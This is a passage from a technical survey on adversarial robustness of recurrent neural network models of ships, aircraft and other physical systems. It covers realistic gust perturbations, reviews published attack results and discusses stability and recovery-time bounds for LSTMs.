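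Steps and pulses break any rate limit, so for a measured rudder angle each jump has to become a short ramp.

Gradients still work with these shapes. If $p$ is the height, length or start time of a gust, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = \sum_k \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_k}\,\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial p}$$

and the first factor comes from the same backward pass as before. With only three numbers, the attacker may not need gradients at all. Ten heights, 20 lengths and a start time every five seconds make 36,000 runs over 15 minutes of sailing, and trying them all leaves no risk of stopping at a low local maximum, apart from what lies between the grid points. Trying only two values for each of the 5,400 numbers in an unrestricted perturbation would take $2^{5400}$ runs. The result is also easier to use, since a naval architect can judge whether a 12-metre-per-second gust lasting 20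 seconds is plausible.

One intermediate choice is to write a gust as a sum of B-splines, which are smooth bumps placed at regular intervals. Lakshmanan and colleagues use this in a method to work out which gust an aircraft met from how it moved, but an attacker could use the same curves. With one bump every 30 seconds, about 30 bump heights would describe the wind speed over the ship's whole run.

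For continuous turbulence, engineers pass white noise through a filter that gives it roughly the mix of fast and slow variations in the standard von Kármán model. A search could adjust the noise and keep the filter fixed, which would connect the attack's budget to probability. If each noise value has a variance of 1 and the model is linear, the worst noise with an $\ell_2$ norm of 3 moves a given output by three standard deviations. Random turbulence moves it at least that far in the same direction about once in 740 cases. For an RNN this is only a rough guide to probability, but an ordinary budget provides none.

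### What a single gust misses

A ship that rolls with a period of ten seconds can gather motion from one gust to the next. Suppose its roll angle $\phi$ follows

$$\ddot\phi + 2\zeta\omega\,\dot\phi + \omega^2\phi = \omega^2 w$$

with a damping ratio $\zeta$ of 0.05 and a natural frequency $\omega$ of $2\pi/10$ per second. The attacker may add between 0 and 1 unit of wind. A steady wind of 1 eventually gives a roll of 1, so the roll angles below are multiples of that.

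| Added wind | Free numbers | Highest roll |
|---|---|---|
| One gust of the best length | 3 | 1.6 |
| Five 10-second gusts in a row | 5 | 4.4 |
| 10-second gusts throughout the run | 5 | 5.5 |
| Any wind speed at each second | 900 | 6.9 |

The five numbers for a train of gusts are the height, length, start time, spacing and number of gusts. To reach 6.9, the wind must switch on and off every five seconds, which no real wind does. Using smooth gusts instead reduces the effect by about a fifth, whereas allowing only one gust reduces it by more than three quarters. A tester who uses single gusts to keep the search realistic would therefore badly underestimate how far this ship can roll, and could fail to notice that a model predicts such rolling wrongly.

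The effect depends on the timing of the gusts. If each gust lasts 12 seconds instead of 10, the roll settles into swings that peak at only 2.1. A fixed list with one gust train would probably miss the worst case, so the search should vary the spacing. Estimating how often the wind gusts in such a steady rhythm requires weather records.

### How Airbus tests air-data monitors against wind

Some unusually specific published wind tests come from aviation, in a project that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) calls New Air Data Monitoring (NADIR). Aircraft carry several copies of the sensors that measure airspeed and angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Icing or faulty maintenance can make several copies wrong in the same way, so comparing them does not reveal the error. The project's goal is to find monitors that detect such faults.

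Goupil (2026), in *Robustness Cases*, sets out Airbus's tests for the candidate designs. A design passes if it raises no alarm while all the sensors are working. The artificial wind profiles include:

| Wind | Highest speed | Timing | Fastest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal wind shear | 90 knots | Reached in 190 seconds | 0.47 knots per second |
| Horizontal wind shear | 125 knots | Reached in 380 seconds | 0.33 knots per second |
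| Horizontal wind shear | 180 knots | Reached in 760 seconds | 0.24 knots per second |
| Vertical gust | 10 knots | Lasts 10 seconds, with a 2-second ramp | 5 knots per second |
| Headwind or tailwind gust | 30 knots | Lasts 5 seconds, with a 2-second ramp | 15 knots per second |

The shear profiles, which draw on worldwide extremes, show why a single rate limit is too crude for wind. A limit of 0.47 knots per second would let the wind change by 360 knots in 760 seconds, twice the change in the test. A search could apply all three limits to the slow part of the wind and set a separate limit for short gusts.

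Two more profiles make the wind depend on altitude. The wind strengthens steadily up to a reference altitude and weakens above it, with peaks of about 133 and 296 knots. How quickly the aircraft meets this wind depends on how fast it climbs or descends, so working out the input sequence requires simulating the flight.

Goupil adds four wind profiles reconstructed from real flights, because the artificial ones are limited. In the first, an aircraft descended through a strong tailwind and sinking air, and its high-angle-of-attack protection activated. The second contains 90 seconds of severe turbulence. In the third, an aircraft rose and fell violently for three to four seconds in a cloud, injuring cabin crew. The fourth contains turbulence in cruise at about 30,000 feet.

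The control tests start from steady flight. After 10 seconds, the testers move the pilot's stick fully back, hold it there for 10 seconds and release it. They repeat this with the stick fully forward, then run a test with two small steps. In another test, they speed the aircraft up by about 1 knot per second to its maximum speed and slow it down again. They repeat all these tests at different weights, altitudes and flap settings. They then use a very long, calm cruise flight to check that the monitor's output doesn't drift or get stuck at a limit, which is a sensible test for any model that runs on its own state.

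These are fixed tests, not adversarial searches, and Goupil acknowledges that they can't cover every combination. Each artificial gust occurs once, always at the same starting time, so a series of gusts timed to match one of the aircraft's own oscillations would be tested only if one of the four real flights happened to contain it. The published shapes would still be a good starting point for a search over heights, lengths and spacings.

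NADIR doesn't always fit the subject of neural networks well, since Goupil's document doesn't name a neural network of any kind. EASA's description of the project allows designs based on physical models, data or both. One related design, from Porcescu's (2026) TU Delft thesis *An Analytical Redundancy Framework for Detecting Common-Cause Failures*, uses unscented Kalman filters rather than a neural network. These filters combine equations of motion with measurements to estimate the aircraft's state. TU Delft is Airbus's partner in NADIR, and Porcescu tested the design on fault scenarios defined by Airbus and in an Airbus simulator.

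Airbus does have a recurrent design for a similar task. In *Data Fusion and Data-driven Estimation for Air Data Sensors Fault Diagnosis*, Lima Lopes, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026) trained LSTMs on about 100 hours of flight-test data to estimate the angle of attack and the total and static air pressures from which an aircraft derives its airspeed and altitude. Their system compares each measurement with an estimate and reports a fault if the two differ too much. They demonstrate it on a simulated fault in which ice makes the angle-of-attack sensor less sensitive. NADIR's technical lead at Airbus supervises this work, but the researchers don't present it as part of NADIR. *Neural Network Enabled Synthetic Air Data System* (2026) also proposes an RNN, which estimates the angle of attack and the sideslip angle when the usual sensors are missing.

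Goupil's wind tests would suit such a network well. A gust changes the angle of attack, and if the LSTM's estimate lags behind the sensor, the system may flag a healthy sensor as faulty. The network's inputs are satellite positioning data, inertial measurements and the positions of the control surfaces. A gust changes all of these together, in a way that depends on the aircraft and its autopilot, so the search has to put the gust into a flight simulator and pass the resulting signals to the network, rather than adding it directly to the inputs. Many simulators provide no gradients, in which case the search would need a black-box method.

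### Gusts expressed as control movements

Some learned models have no wind input at all because their training data record only the controls. To test such a model against a gust, an engineer can look for the control movement that would have had the same effect, known as a control-equivalent gust input. In a linear system with a control $u$ and a gust $w$,

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + G w_k$$

the equivalent control $c_k$ satisfies $B c_k = G w_k$. If the state is a single number, with $B = 0.6$ and $G = 0.3$, a gust of 2 has the same effect as a control movement of 1. With several state variables and one control, there is usually no exact solution, since a gust might lift and tilt a helicopter in proportions that its controls can't copy. The engineer then has to settle for the movement that gives the most similar response.

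Sinha, Hayajnh and Prasad (2025), in *Development of Rotor Control Equivalent Gust Input (RCEGI) Models*, trained neural networks to find this movement for a rotorcraft in a vertical gust. One type of model expresses the movement as control inputs along the aircraft's body axes, and the other as inputs to the rotor. Their first LSTMs, which used a single input signal, reacted late and reproduced sudden changes poorly. Using several measurements of the vehicle's response and more hidden neurons made the predictions much more accurate. Bidirectional LSTMs, which read the sequence from both ends, further reduced the delay and the errors during sudden changes. The networks also did better than inverted linear models, particularly where the vehicle's behaviour was nonlinear.

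A bidirectional network uses later measurements to compute earlier control movements. A tester with a complete simulation already has those measurements, but a controller in flight would have to wait for them.

Sinha and colleagues developed the method for flight control, but it could also keep an attack realistic. The search would choose a gust's height, length and start time, simulate the rotorcraft's response, convert that response into a control movement, and add the movement to the learned model's control input. No pilot or motor has to make this movement, so the usual limits on how fast the controls can move don't apply, and it may be faster than any movement in the training data. The conversion also introduces errors, which a search for the largest deviation could exploit. Feeding the converted movement back into the simulator, without the gust, would show whether it reproduces the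 gust's effect.

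## What have attacks found in models of ships, aircraft and other machines?

Between 2020 and 2022, research groups in Stuttgart and Sydney searched for worst-case inputs to recurrent models of a ship, a fighter aircraft, an electronic circuit and a chain of springs. Each time, ordinary networks were more sensitive than networks built to have a limited gain. It is less clear how much this sensitivity worsened their predictions.

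### The patrol ship

Frank and colleagues took their 96 hours of routine sailing data from a simulator of a coastal patrol vessel, extended to include wind and waves. A program steered the ship through turns, circles and other manoeuvres without reacting to where it went. The researchers used 60 per cent of this data for training, 10 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for testing. A further 29 hours of out-of-distribution data cover conditions that the training data didn't, with a wider range of propeller speeds and more frequent changes in rudder angle.

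They trained an LSTM, a simple RNN and a "feedback RNN", which puts nonlinear functions in a loop around a linear system. They also trained constrained versions of the feedback RNN, in which the weights must satisfy conditions that guarantee a maximum gain. They set the maximum squared gain to 5, 10, 20 or 40 before training.

They then attacked the best model of each type, starting from the recorded validation sequences. One search took 1,000 gradient steps per sequence to maximise the incremental gain. The other took 2,000 steps to maximise the ratio of total output to total input:

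$$\frac{\sum_k \|\hat y_k^{\text{pert}}\|^2}{\sum_k \|u_k+\vartheta_k\|^2}$$

where $\hat y^{\text{pert}}$ is the prediction for the perturbed input. In the unconstrained models, the searches found higher gains than the limits guaranteed for the constrained ones. The loosest of those limits, 40, corresponds to a plain gain of 6.3. Frank and colleagues warn that such sequences can produce dangerous predictions, such as a "swing-up" of the roll angle, in which the roll builds up from one swing to the next.

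A swing-up may be a correct prediction, though, because well-timed gusts can also build up a real ship's roll. Frank and colleagues could have checked this by running the perturbed inputs in their simulator with the same waves, but they didn't, so their results measure the model's sensitivity rather than its error.

The search also had no physical limits. This matters for the angle at which the wind meets the ship, which depends on the ship's heading. *ReLiNet* (Baier, Aspandi and Staab, 2023) models the same ship but treats this angle as an output to be predicted. Frank and colleagues treat it as an input, so their search can move the rudder without changing the wind angle. If the rudder movement turns the ship by 40 degrees, the wind in the perturbed sequence turns by 40 degrees with it. Separate limits on each input would not prevent this. The search would have to recompute the wind angle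 from the ship's new heading.

### Two ratios, one of them unreliable

Another problem with the ratio of total output to total input is that it omits $\gamma_0$, the constant in the definition of finite gain that accounts for output from the starting state. A ship that is already sailing keeps moving for a while whatever its inputs do, so the search can raise the ratio by cancelling the recorded inputs. This makes the denominator small while the numerator stays well above zero.

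For example, the system $x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + 0.1\,u_k$ has a true gain of 1. If it starts at a state of 1 and receives no input, its squared outputs add up to 5.26. If it instead receives small inputs whose squares add up to 0.01, the ratio of summed squared outputs to summed squared inputs is around 500. A ship model could therefore score very badly for correctly predicting that the ship doesn't stop at once.

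Frank and colleagues' search can't have gone that far in the constrained models, because it never came close to their limits, but it may have gone further in the others. The incremental gain is the more reliable result because it avoids the problem. Both runs begin in the same state, so any difference between the outputs must come from the inputs.

Even that search may have been limited in how far it could move the inputs. Frank and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, a standard optimiser that changes each number by roughly the learning rate at every step. If they also used Adam for the attack, with their learning rate of 0.001, 1,000 steps would probably not have moved any input by much more than 1. Larger perturbations might have produced a higher gain.

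### What the limits cost in accuracy

The constrained models were less accurate. The table gives the best validation result for each type of network. The error is the average of five typical errors, one for each output.

| Network | Limit on squared gain | Mean error | Epochs trained | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | None | 0.032 | 2,000 | 28 min |
| Feedback RNN | None | 0.045 | 2,000 | 1 h 24 min |
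| Simple RNN | None | 0.047 | 2,000 | 32 min |
| Constrained feedback RNN | 5 | 0.098 | 344 | 1 h 52 min |
| Constrained feedback RNN | 10 | 0.094 | 511 | 3 h 53 min |
| Constrained feedback RNN | 20 | 0.092 | 427 | 3 h 11 min |
| Constrained feedback RNN | 40 | 0.106 | 503 | 4 h 4 min |

The constraints more than doubled the feedback RNN's error, from 0.045 to at least 0.092. This is the fairest comparison because the constrained and unconstrained versions have the same structure.

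But the limit of 40, in the last row, gave the worst result. Every network that satisfies a limit of 20 also satisfies a limit of 40, so the looser limit should allow at least as good a fit. Frank and colleagues suspect the training procedure. When an update would break the constraints, their program tries up to 100 smaller updates, and training ends if none works. All the constrained models in the table stopped after 344 to 511 of the planned 2,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They may have got stuck at the edge of the permitted region, close to where they started.

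Some of the lost accuracy therefore probably comes from how these networks were trained and not from the limit on their gain, but it is impossible to say how much without a better training method. Network size also mattered a lot. Frank and colleagues tried 12 simple RNNs with no limit on gain, and 7 of them had larger errors than the best constrained model.

Later work tries to avoid this loss of accuracy. In *Robust recurrent neural network for system identification with prior knowledge* (2023), Frank plans to start from a linear approximation of the ship's equations, so that the constrained network only has to learn the difference between it and the real motion, and hypothesizes that this will restore accuracy. *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (2026) formulates training as a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.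 Its method can enforce incremental input-to-state stability, which means that the effect of the starting state fades and the effect of input differences stays bounded. This guarantee is different from a chosen limit on the gain.

### A fighter aircraft on a shaker

In a ground test, engineers attached a shaker to the wing of an F-16 and recorded the vibrations with three accelerometers. The test had seven runs of 73,728 samples each, and the shaker's signal combined many sine waves and differed in strength among the runs. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, trained several networks on four of the runs to predict the accelerations and tested them on the other three.

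Their own network, the recurrent equilibrium network (REN), also combines a linear system with nonlinear functions. Unlike the ship models, it lets the nonlinear functions feed into one another within a time step. Its design guarantees that the effect of the starting state fades, and the engineer can add a limit on the incremental gain. All the networks had about 118,000 parameters.

Revay and colleagues then changed the input by less than 0.05 in the $\ell_2$ norm and measured how far the predictions moved. They report incremental gains of 980, 290, 37 and 8.6. The gains of 980 and 290 almost certainly belong to the simple RNN and the LSTM, respectively, while 37 and 8.6 match the RENs limited to gains of 40 and 10. They say that RENs were typically about a tenth as sensitive as the simple RNN, and their RENs with no set limit reached gains of 85 to 91.

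If the attacked sequence was as long as the training sequences, 1,024 steps, each signal would have a typical norm of about 32, because the data were standardised, and the three outputs together would have a norm of about 55. The norm of the perturbation would then be less than 0.2 per cent of the norm of the input.

| Network | Incremental gain | Output change for a perturbation of 0.05 | Share of a typical output |
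|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 980 | 49 | 88% |
| LSTM | 290 | 14.5 | 26% |
| REN limited to 40 | 37 | 1.9 | 3% |
| REN limited to 10 | 8.6 | 0.43 | 0.8% |

A gain of 980 can matter even without an attack. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, which is 1 per cent of the signal's, has a typical component of 0.01 along any single direction, including the worst one. If the simple RNN responded roughly linearly, and were as sensitive around ordinary vibrations as around the sequence in the attack, this component alone would move its output by about 10, or 18 per cent of a typical output.

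### Was the aircraft itself that sensitive?

An F-16 has strong resonances, so an accurate model of it needs a fairly high gain. The next table gives an idea of how high, using results for the REN version in which the connections within a time step form no loops. The other version gave similar results. The error is the size of the prediction error on the test runs, as a percentage of the size of the recorded signal.

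| Limit on the gain | Highest gain found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

The REN limited to 10 is the most robust of these models as measured by gain, but its error is nearly twice that of the REN with no set limit. It probably underestimates how strongly the aircraft vibrates.

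Revay and colleagues found that RENs with loose limits were slightly more accurate than the LSTM. The LSTM's gain was 980, about three times the highest REN gain of 290. Nothing in the test data required a gain as high as either, although no one applied the perturbed signal to the aircraft to check.

For F-16 models with limits of 10 to 40, the search found gains within about 12 per cent of the limit. Frank and colleagues attribute the much wider gap in their ship study to cautious approximations, but these may not be the whole reason, since the RENs' limits rely on similar approximations. A bound may become tight when it restricts a model that would otherwise be more sensitive. With a limit of 100, which hardly restricted the REN, the search found a gain of only 61. The gaps may also differ because Frank and colleagues started only from recorded sailing, whereas Revay and colleagues could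 choose both the input sequences and the starting state.

How much accuracy a network loses when it is made robust also depends on its structure. Before RENs, the same researchers had developed a "robust RNN", which lacks the connections RENs have between nonlinear functions within a time step. When the networks were guaranteed only that the effect of the starting state fades, the robust RNN's error on the F-16 data was 24 per cent and the REN's was 16 per cent. Frank and colleagues' ship networks lack the same connections, so a REN might have lost less accuracy on the ship. Its training also would not have stopped at the edge of a permitted region, because any choice of its parameters satisfies the limit.

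### A noisy circuit

Revay and colleagues repeated the comparison on a Wiener-Hammerstein system, which passes a signal through a linear filter, a nonlinear function without memory, and another linear filter. The task was to predict the system's output voltage. The training data contained strong random disturbances inside the system, which were absent from the test data, a mixture of sine waves and a sine sweep.

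Here the RENs were about 1 per cent as sensitive as the simple RNN. On the test signal made of mixed sine waves, the RNN's prediction was erratic and jumped sharply, even though the input was unperturbed. This is more direct evidence of a defect than a high gain, because the prediction can be compared with the recorded output. A low limit on the gain prevents such jumps unless the input also changes a lot.

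The amount of training data may partly explain why the gap was ten times wider than for the F-16. The circuit models had about 42,000 parameters and only 16,384 training samples, all affected by noise, so the RNN could have learned some of the noise as if it were the system's behaviour. The F-16 models had nearly three times as many parameters but 18 times as many samples. Training the same networks on more circuit data would test this explanation.

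### Four masses on springs

The clearest link between low sensitivity and good predictions on new data comes from a simulation by Revay and colleagues in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*. The simulated system was four masses in a row, joined by springs and dampers, and the models had to predict the position of the last mass from the force on the first. The springs become four times stiffer when their length changes by more than one unit, which makes the system nonlinear.

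During training, the force stayed constant for a random time of up to 20 seconds and then jumped to a new value, with a standard deviation of 3 newtons across values. The researchers trained on 100 sequences of 1,000 steps, at five steps per second, with some measurement noise. They tested each model on 300 sequences at each of several force levels, both weaker and stronger than in training.

At the training level, the LSTM and the robust RNN were about equally accurate, but the search found a much higher gain in the LSTM. Above and below that level, errors grew quickly in the LSTM and the simple RNN and more slowly in the networks with guaranteed stability. The robust RNN was the best model at every level. With forces of 10 newtons, it still followed the simulated motion, while the LSTM and the simple RNN were far off for long stretches. Training took 38 seconds per epoch for the robust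 RNN, 19 for the LSTM and 10 for the simple RNN.

The LSTM can't predict positions beyond a certain limit, a handicap that has little to do with robustness. The limit exists because its output is a linear function of hidden values that stay between −1 and 1. If a stronger force pushes the last mass past this limit, the LSTM's prediction must be wrong. All the other networks used the ReLU activation function, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its values can grow without limit.

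This makes the simple RNN the better comparison. It used the same activation function as the stable networks and still did much worse. But the task may have suited the robust RNN particularly well, because that network contains a linear system as one of its parts. A steady force of a quarter of a newton is enough to push a loaded spring into its stiff range, so under forces of several newtons the chain behaves much like a linear system. The robust RNN might not have the same advantage with a machine that behaved very differently under strong forces, such as a ship close to capsizing.

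### Comparing the numbers

The ship study gives squared gains, so its limit of 40 represents a much smaller gain than the 37 found for the F-16.

| Result | Plain gain | Squared gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ship, strictest limit | 2.2 | 5 |
| Ship, loosest limit | 6.3 | 40 |
| F-16, REN limited to 10 | 8.6 | 74 |
| F-16, REN limited to 40 | 37 | about 1,400 |
| F-16, LSTM | 290 | about 84,000 |
| F-16, simple RNN | 980 | about 960,000 |

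Even after this conversion, we can't conclude that the F-16 models are more fragile than the ship models, because their inputs and outputs have different scales. The gain also depends on the number of sensors. If all three accelerometers on the F-16 recorded the same vibration, the gain would be 1.7 times as high as with only one, because the norm adds up the squares of all the outputs.

The searches also differed, since only the ship search compared each perturbed sequence with a recorded one. Longer sequences cannot lower the true maximum, because an attacker can leave the extra steps unperturbed.

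Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems. On the F-16 data, the simple RNN was about 11 times as sensitive as the most sensitive REN, and the LSTM about 3 times. But an LSTM trained on data from another machine may behave differently. Heinrich and colleagues, for instance, found that an LSTM for forecasting wind power was hard to disturb.

### Did the sensitive models do worse on new data?

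The constrained models clearly generalised better for the springs, but the ship results are less clear. Frank and colleagues report that the constrained ship models generalise slightly better, because their errors grew less on out-of-distribution data. For two of the constrained models, the mean error a little more than doubled, from about 0.09 on routine test data to 0.20 on out-of-distribution data. The results for the unconstrained models include a mean error of 0.05 on routine data and one of 0.21 on out-of-distribution data.

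A ratio of errors flatters a model that was poor to begin with. A model that always predicted the average motion would have a large error on both data sets, and its ratio might look excellent. What matters to someone who uses the model is the error on the new data itself, and here the means are almost equal. The separate outputs show a large difference:

| Typical error on out-of-distribution data | Two constrained models | One unconstrained model |
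|---|---|---|
| Forward speed (m/s) | 0.54 and 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Sideways speed (m/s) | 0.40 and 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Turning rate (degrees per second) | 0.80 and 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Roll angle (degrees) | 2.1 and 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Mean of all five outputs, as published | 0.199 and 0.200 | 0.206 |

The constrained models were better only at predicting the forward speed. Their errors were about twice as large for roll angle and more than twice as large for turning rate. The mean error does not show this because it adds metres per second to radians, and the two speeds make up about 95 per cent of the total. An engineer concerned about a ship's roll would choose the unconstrained model on this evidence, even though it is more sensitive.

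The advantage in forward speed makes sense because the new data cover a wider range of propeller speeds, and the propeller drives the ship forward. A model with a limited gain can't respond too strongly to propeller speeds absent from its training data, so its errors there stay moderate. This benefit is real but narrower than the ratio of mean errors suggests.

The more sensitive RENs were more accurate on the F-16 test data. All seven F-16 runs used the same type of signal at different strengths. If the runs are numbered by strength, the test strengths lie between those used for training, so the test did not measure accuracy outside that range. The circuit test also included a sine sweep, which the training data did not contain.

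The type of training data also matters. The ship recordings imitate routine operation, so a search soon reaches inputs unlike any in the recordings. Baier and colleagues also modelled a quadcopter, using recordings of an expert pilot's aerobatics, where the controls change irregularly. Their LSTM was the most accurate model. Training on such varied movements probably gives a network more chances to correct exaggerated responses, but only attacking both the ship and quadcopter models could confirm this.

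The most informative test for the ship would use unusual wind, since the description of the out-of-distribution data mentions only the propeller and the rudders. A few hours of simulated sailing with short, strong gusts would show whether the unconstrained models still predict the roll angle best or wrongly predict heavy rolling after every gust.

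## How do the errors grow, and how long do they last?

A gust's effect can stay in the hidden state after the gust has ended. To see for how long, take two copies of a model with one state, $x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + b\,u_k$. Suppose a disturbance hits only one copy and leaves their states $e_0$ apart, and that both receive the same inputs afterwards. The shared inputs cancel when we subtract one copy from the other, so after $k$ more steps the difference is

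$$e_k = a^k e_0$$

With $a = 0.9$, the difference falls to 1 per cent of its initial value in 44 steps. With $a = 0.99$, it takes 459 steps, more than half of the patrol ship's 15-minute run. The size of the disturbance matters much less. With $a = 0.9$, if $e_0$ doubles, the error takes only about seven more steps to fall below a fixed threshold.

### The forget gate as a changing factor

In an LSTM, the forget gate plays the part of $a$. If we ignore the feedback through the hidden state, the difference between two cell entries shrinks by the gate's value at every step:

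$$e_k = f_{k-1} f_{k-2} \cdots f_0\, e_0$$

Unlike $a$, the gate changes with the input. Suppose a gate computes $\sigma(1.2u + 2.2)$, where $u$ is the standardised wind speed. Its value is 0.90 in average wind, 0.99 in wind two standard deviations above average, and 0.20 in wind three standard deviations below. The same error therefore lasts 44 steps in average wind, about 460 in strong wind and 3 in calm conditions. An attacker can make an error last longer by placing a disturbance just before a long spell of strong wind, and a developer who tests recovery only in calm conditions will greatly underestimate how long errors can last.

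*Backward Coherence and Hidden-State Stability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses the forget gate's largest value as the LSTM's contraction factor, the factor by which differences are guaranteed to shrink at each step. The guarantee fails if any forget gate saturates at 1, which according to the paper is common in tasks that need very long memory, such as series with slow trends. In an experiment on recordings of human activity, the measured factor was 0.998. At that rate, an error takes 2,301 steps to shrink to 1 per cent of its original size.

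Feedback through the hidden state can make an error permanent, even without a forget gate. The earlier model $h_{k+1} = \tanh(2h_k + u_k)$ can rest at either 0.958 or −0.958. If the state is resting at 0.958, a one-step input of −1.8 disturbs it only temporarily, and it returns to within 0.01 of its resting value six steps later. An input of −2, only about a tenth larger in magnitude, pushes the state just below zero, after which it settles permanently at −0.958.

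### Incremental input-to-state stability

Control theory has a property that rules out permanent errors of this kind. A model is incrementally input-to-state stable (δISS) if any two runs, $a$ and $b$, satisfy

$$\|x^a_k - x^b_k\| \;\le\; \beta\big(\|x^a_0 - x^b_0\|,\,k\big) + \gamma\Big(\max_{j<k}\|u^a_j-u^b_j\|\Big)$$

The function $\beta$ bounds the effect of different starting states and must go to zero as $k$ grows. The function $\gamma$ bounds the effect of different inputs and must be zero when the inputs agree. For the one-state model with $0<a<1$ and $b>0$, $\beta$ is $a^k$ times the initial difference and $\gamma$ is $b/(1-a)$ times the largest input difference. Once a disturbance has ended, we can treat the disturbed and undisturbed states as new starting states, so $\beta$ alone bounds the remaining difference between them.

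Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, derived a test for this property that needs only an LSTM's weights and a limit on its inputs. They first calculate the largest values that the three gates can take for any allowed input and any hidden state, here written $\bar f$, $\bar\imath$ and $\bar o$, and the largest candidate value, $\bar g$. No cell entry can then exceed $\bar c = \bar\imath\,\bar g/(1-\bar f)$ if it starts below that limit. The test uses the matrix

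$$A = \begin{bmatrix} \bar f & q \\ \bar o\,\bar f & \;\bar o\,q + \tfrac14\tanh(\bar c)\,\|U_o\| \end{bmatrix}, \qquad q = \tfrac14\|U_f\|\,\bar c + \bar\imath\,\|U_c\| + \tfrac14\|U_i\|\,\bar g$$

The factor ¼ is the steepest slope of $\sigma$. If two runs receive the same inputs, multiplying $A$ by the current differences in cell state and hidden state gives upper limits on the differences at the next step. The LSTM is δISS if the spectral radius of $A$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1, because repeated multiplication then shrinks these limits to zero. The spectral radius is at least $\bar f$, so if a forget gate can come close to 1, this condition can at best guarantee slow recovery.

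Engineers can check after training that the spectral radius is below 1, or add a penalty during training that pushes it below 1. *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) extends the conditions to networks with several layers and tests them on data from a brake-by-wire system.

The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails it may still recover from every disturbance. It also covers only inputs within the chosen limit. Raising the limit to include a stronger gust increases the largest gate values and makes the test harder to pass.

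A model that passes can still react strongly while the disturbance lasts. The effects of a disturbance decay at the same rate in the systems $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + 0.1u_k$ and $x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + 100u_k$, but the second has an incremental gain a thousand times higher. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), which uses recurrent models in robot control, makes the same distinction and requires a separate limit on the gain.

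Errors can also grow before they fade. Suppose one layer has a factor of 0.9 and passes its state on to a second layer with the same factor. An error of 1 in the first layer produces an error of 3.9 in the second after about ten steps, and the second layer needs 88 steps to get below 0.01, compared with 44 for a single layer. δISS also does not guarantee accuracy, because the model returns to the prediction it would have made without the disturbance, and that prediction may have been wrong.

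### Recovery time

δISS guarantees that an LSTM recovers, but not within any particular time. Yoshihara and colleagues define the recovery time as the number of steps between the end of a disturbance and the point from which the output stays within a tolerance $e$ of the undisturbed output. A brief return doesn't count if the output later leaves the tolerance again. If it never comes back for good, the recovery time is infinite.

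This time depends on the disturbance, on the inputs before and after it, and on the starting state, so nobody can measure it for every case. Yoshihara and colleagues therefore derive an upper bound from the weights alone. They assume the worst, that the disturbance has left the two states at opposite ends of the region that the LSTM can reach, and count how many steps $\beta$ needs to bring the output difference below $e$. For one layer with $n$ cells, the bound is the first $t$ after which

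$$\|V\|\;\mu(t)\;\rho(A)^t\; 2\sqrt{n}\;\bar s \;\le\; e$$

always holds. Here $\rho(A)$ is the spectral radius, $\bar s$ describes the size of the reachable region, $V$ is the output matrix, and $\mu(t)$ allows for temporary growth.

They also tighten the matrix itself. Terzi and colleagues calculate the largest gate values as if every hidden value could reach 1. But those gate values keep the hidden values below 1, which lowers the largest possible gate values, and so on. Each round lowers the spectral radius or leaves it unchanged. The result holds only if the LSTM starts within this smaller range of states, as it does when it starts from zero. An engineer who uses an initializer network would have to check the state it supplies.

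For example, consider a one-unit LSTM in which every input weight is 0.05, every recurrent weight is 0.5, every bias is zero, and inputs lie between −1 and 1. The original matrix has a spectral radius of 0.974 and the refined one 0.662. Ignoring the constants in the bound, an error would take 176 steps to fall to 1 per cent of its initial size at the first rate and 12 at the second. With a constant input of 0.5, small errors actually shrink by a factor of about 0.64 per step, which is close to the refined figure.

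Yoshihara and colleagues tested the refinement on 20 one-unit LSTMs with random input weights between 0 and 0.1 and random recurrent weights between 0 and 1. They held the input at 0.5, raised it to 1.0 for a single step, and measured the recovery. Twenty rounds of refinement lowered the spectral radius by 32 per cent on average, after which all 20 models passed the test. The estimated recovery times also moved closer to the measured ones.

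This is an easy case because the input weights are so small that the hidden state stays far below 1, which makes the original calculation much too cautious. If we raise the input weights from 0.05 to 1, the refinement lowers the spectral radius only from 1.72 to 1.64 and provides no guarantee. The refinement also helped much less in the study's more realistic experiment.

### Two water tanks

That experiment used a simulated pair of tanks, in which a pump fills the upper tank and the upper tank drains into the lower. An LSTM with 22 units received the pump setting and noisy measurements of both water levels, and predicted the levels one step ahead. Yoshihara and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

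$$\text{loss} = \text{mean absolute error} + \lambda\,\max\{\rho(A) - 1 + \varepsilon,\;0\}$$

The penalty disappears once the spectral radius is at most 0.9 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or at most 0.5 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. A threshold below 0.5 was hardly an option, because the paper's formula never puts a gate's largest value below 0.5. The recovery test made both level readings 1 unit too high for 11 steps. Recovery tended to get faster and the predictions less accurate as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5.

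This task probably understates the loss of accuracy. The network receives the current water levels at every step, so it needs memory mainly to smooth out sensor noise. A ship model that runs for 900 steps without measurements has to store information about the ship's motion in its hidden state, and a limit of 0.5 would erase nearly all of that information within seconds.

Yoshihara and colleagues also compared the penalty ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) with a method that changes only the training data. They added random pulses to the level readings, about one every 1,000 steps. Each pulse lasted 10 steps and had a random height of up to 1, 5 or 10 units. The middle limit is 3 in the description of the method but 5 in the results. They then tested every network with false readings of three sizes. The paper gives no unit for the recovery times, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

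| | Ordinary training | Pulses up to 1 | Pulses up to 5 | Pulses up to 10 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
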